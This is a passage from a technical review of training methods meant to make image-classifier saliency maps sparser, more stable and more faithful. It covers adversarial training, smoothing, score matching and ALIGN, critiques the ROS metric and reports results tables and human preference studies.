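They reproduced it with images of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. An ordinary network gave the first five positions the same gradient, as the sum $x_1 + \dots + x_5$ would. That gradient is correct as a derivative, because putting a 1 in any of the five positions would change the score, but it doesn't show which position holds the evidence in this image.

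Adversarial training helps because it favors networks that ignore small values. If the five numbers sum to 1, an attacker who lowers each by 0.35 brings the sum to −0.75 and flips the prediction. A network that ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 resists this attack because only the position with the real evidence still counts. Its gradient is zero at the four empty positions. Shah and colleagues found this kind of map when they trained against attacks of size 0.35.

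BlockMNIST gives good evidence that adversarial training can stop saliency maps from highlighting regions that don't affect the prediction. It can't show what happens with a misleading background, because its square pattern carries no information about the class.

### The curvature argument

Small changes to an image can change its gradient map considerably. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, link this to curvature, meaning how quickly the slope itself changes. They use a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. If a small change turns $x$ into $x'$, the mean value theorem and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

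$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_z|H''(z)|\ \|w\|^2\ \|x'-x\|$$

The map is stable if the function bends little and the weights are small. For Integrated Gradients with baseline $u$, the corresponding bound is

$$\Big(\sup_z|H'(z)|\,\|w\| + \tfrac12 \sup_z|H''(z)|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-u\|\Big)\|x'-x\|$$

so the slope and the distance from the baseline matter too.

This model is too simple to explain why a map moves from one part of a picture to another. Its gradient always points along $w$, so the map can become stronger or weaker, but its pixels keep the same relative values. For deep networks, where the relative values can also change, the argument is only a motivation for smoother training.

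### Sparsity and stability on three datasets

Bhusal and colleagues trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each dataset they compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra smoothing block. The block blurs each channel of an early feature map $A$ with a 3×3 Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original:

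$$A + \text{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 for an even map and close to 1 if one pixel holds almost all the saliency. For stability, they used relative output stability (ROS), which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits and takes the largest value over nearby images with the same prediction, so lower is better. They computed both on 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly.

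| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini, gradient | Gini, Integrated Gradients | ROS, gradient | ROS, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 0.77 | 11.03 | 7.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 0.83 | 13.12 | 9.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 11.77 | 8.56 |
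| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 2.33 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 2.55 | 4.48 |
| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 2.54 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 2.74 | 5.56 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 2.88 | 5.60 |
| ImageNette, with smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 0.67 | 2.77 | 5.57 |

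Adversarial training made the maps sparser on every dataset, though only slightly on ImageNette, and lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points. It also made the maps more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the image, and smoothing increased that stability further.

ROS got worse in all six comparisons. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that an adversarially trained network's map can change noticeably while its prediction and logits barely move. This may be true, but ROS exaggerates the problem because it divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. For example, if a small change to an image alters an ordinary network's map by 60% and its logits by 0.3, the ratio is 2. If the same change alters an adversarially trained network's map by 30% and its logits by 0.1, the ratio is 3. The second map is twice as stable, but its ROS is worse because adversarial training has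 stabilised the logits even more than the map. ROS also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original value, so tiny changes in pixels near zero make sparse maps score worse.

Smoothing lowered ROS compared with adversarial training alone, but never to the level of ordinary training. For gradient maps on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised ROS by 0.22, and smoothing lowered it by only 0.01. Placing the smoothing block later in the CIFAR-10 network gave slightly worse ROS than leaving it out.

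The variation between training runs may be as large as these effects. The paper's formula gives the Gaussian filter a standard deviation of about 4.6 pixels for a 28-pixel image, which makes it almost identical to a mean filter within a 3×3 window. Yet on Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients had a ROS of 8.56 with the Gaussian filter and 10.18 with the mean filter, one better and one worse than the 9.19 without smoothing.

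To test faithfulness, Bhusal and colleagues removed the most salient pixels, filled the gaps using neighbouring pixels and measured how much accuracy fell. With adversarial training, the score for Integrated Gradients (higher is better) rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but barely changed on Fashion-MNIST. Smoothing raised the score for gradient maps on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19 but lowered the score for Integrated Gradients on two of the three datasets.

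### What 65 people preferred

Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps, one from each of three networks for each of 20 images, without knowing which network produced which map. They used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end, they saw maps from all three networks side by side and chose the easiest to understand.

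| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students often called the ordinary maps too noisy and the adversarial ones sharp but incomplete. Some said that the smoothed maps matched the object better. These are judgements of plausibility, since the students could not check what the networks used. The trust ratings are a reason for caution, because the students trusted the two adversarially trained networks more, although these were about ten points less accurate on the datasets in the study.

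### The density model inside a classifier

Cleaner gradients might also reflect what a network has learned about the images themselves. As mentioned earlier, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logits act as a rough model of what each class looks like. They define a joint density over images and classes as

$$p_\theta(x, y=c) = \frac{\exp(z_c(x))}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the total equal one. Dividing by the sum over classes gives back the softmax, so every softmax classifier contains such a model. If all classes are equally common, then $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x\,|\,y=c) = \nabla_x z_c(x)$. The gradient map for "junco" would then show how to change the picture to make it more typical of junco photographs.

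Their hypothesis is that gradient maps look meaningful when this implicit density fits the real images. To improve the fit, they used score matching, which minimises the following average over training images:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 z_c(x)\big) + \tfrac12\|\nabla_x z_c(x)\|^2\Big]$$

The score-matching loss is low when real images are at peaks of the logit, with a small slope and a downward curve in every direction. Calculating the curvature exactly takes a lot of compute, so the researchers estimated it by comparing the logits of the image with and without slight noise. They also trained one network to make the fit worse ("anti-score-matching") and another with a plain penalty on the size of the gradient.

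The density models were checked by repeatedly changing random inputs to raise one class's logit, then testing whether a separate classifier recognised the class in the resulting images. The results are for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
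| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern, looking clearest for the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty and noisiest for the one trained with anti-score-matching. Maps from the first two networks were also better at identifying pixels whose removal did little harm to accuracy.

This supports the hypothesis, but smoothness could also explain the results. The gradient penalty isn't designed to fit a density, yet it produced the most recognisable images and reduced accuracy less. The ordinary network also assigned noisy images a higher density than real ones, so a good fit can't fully explain why ordinary gradient maps have any structure.

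Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four networks' maps to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's inputs. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks explained the ordinary network better than its own gradients did, probably because they marked features that most classifiers of these images need. Such maps are useful for studying the data, but they can't reveal a shortcut that only the ordinary network has learned.

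A density model of junco photographs also captures everything typical of them, even grass or sky that appears equally often with other birds. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, therefore revise the account by dividing each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie only on the signal, and argue that robust networks come close to this because they are less sensitive to changes that never occur in real images.

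Whether a background is a distractor depends on the dataset, because it counts as one only if it doesn't help to predict the label. Srinivas and colleagues note that a large, varied set of classes may have no distractors. If snow is more common behind juncos than behind other classes, it is part of the signal, and the ideal classifier's map should mark it.

### Learning the mask along with the classifier

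Hong and colleagues return to matching the map to a mask, but train a second network, the masker, to draw it. In their method, ALIGN, the masker produces a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. With $f_y$ for the classifier's probability for the correct class, the masker's loss is

$$\Big(f_y(x\odot M) - f_y\big(x\odot(1-M)\big) - 1\Big)^2 + \lambda_1\|M\|_1 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The first term rewards a mask that keeps what the classifier needs and leaves nothing useful outside it. The other terms keep the mask small and smooth. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the masker and updating the classifier. The classifier's loss combines cross-entropy, a term that matches its Grad-CAM map to the mask, and a term that makes the maps of blended images consistent.

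Like saliency-guided training, this could reinforce a shortcut. If the classifier relies on snow, the best mask under this loss covers the snow, and the classifier then learns to highlight the snow in its saliency map. The paper's theory doesn't rule this out, because it assumes masks that already separate the object from the background. The masker may also be unable to recognise objects, because it has only two 3×3 convolutions followed by a 1×1 convolution. Unless it also shrinks the image, each mask value depends on a patch of just 5×5 pixels.

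Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, raise the more general concern that saliency methods are unreliable and their maps are therefore a poor signal to optimise.

The accuracy results are nevertheless encouraging. On the four VLCS collections and four locations from Terra Incognita, another image dataset, ALIGN averaged 84.2%, compared with 82.8% without the term that matches the map to the mask. Replacing the learned mask with masks from SAM, a general segmentation model, gave 82.1%, and using the photograph's brightness as the mask gave 82.4%. The learned mask therefore seems to help, but both fixed masks gave lower average accuracy than leaving out the matching term, contrary to Hong and colleagues' claim that they also helped. When trained on one VLCS collection and tested on another, ALIGN beat ordinary training in 8 of 12 pairings and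 raised average accuracy from 64.6% to 65.9%.

The evaluation measured how much confidence the classifier kept when given only the highlighted region, and how much it lost when that region was removed. ALIGN did better than ordinary training in 14 of 16 comparisons, while saliency-guided training did so in only 6. These scores measure faithfulness, but like other such tests, they rely on altered images, which are unusual inputs for the network.

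Four volunteers also compared ALIGN's masks with SAM's, preferring ALIGN's in 149 cases and SAM's in 115. They judged the masker's output, not the classifier's saliency maps. The paper illustrates the maps with two photographs, in which ALIGN's Grad-CAM maps concentrate on a car and on a bird's head and beak.

### Clean maps and the right object

Sparsity, stability and coverage of the object are separate properties. Shuffling the pixel values in a map doesn't change its Gini index, which measures sparsity, and a map that always marks the same patch of snow instead of the object is perfectly stable. The table lists the evidence for each property.

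| Method | Sparser | More stable | Preferred by people | On the right features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-guided training | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Yes for some networks on artificial time series; example maps only for photographs |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes under image noise; worse ROS | Yes | Yes on BlockMNIST, where the background is uninformative |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | About the same as without smoothing | Yes under image noise; small, uneven gains in ROS | Yes | Some students' comments only |
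| Score matching | Less noisy by eye | Not tested for maps | Not tested | Not tested against known objects |
| ALIGN | Encouraged, but not measured | Not tested | Its masks, by a small margin | Two example maps; indirect support from accuracy on new collections |

Planted shortcuts like those of Dembinsky and colleagues would provide the missing test. If a method makes the map sparser and more stable without changing what the network relies on, the network will still fail when the corner square no longer matches the class.
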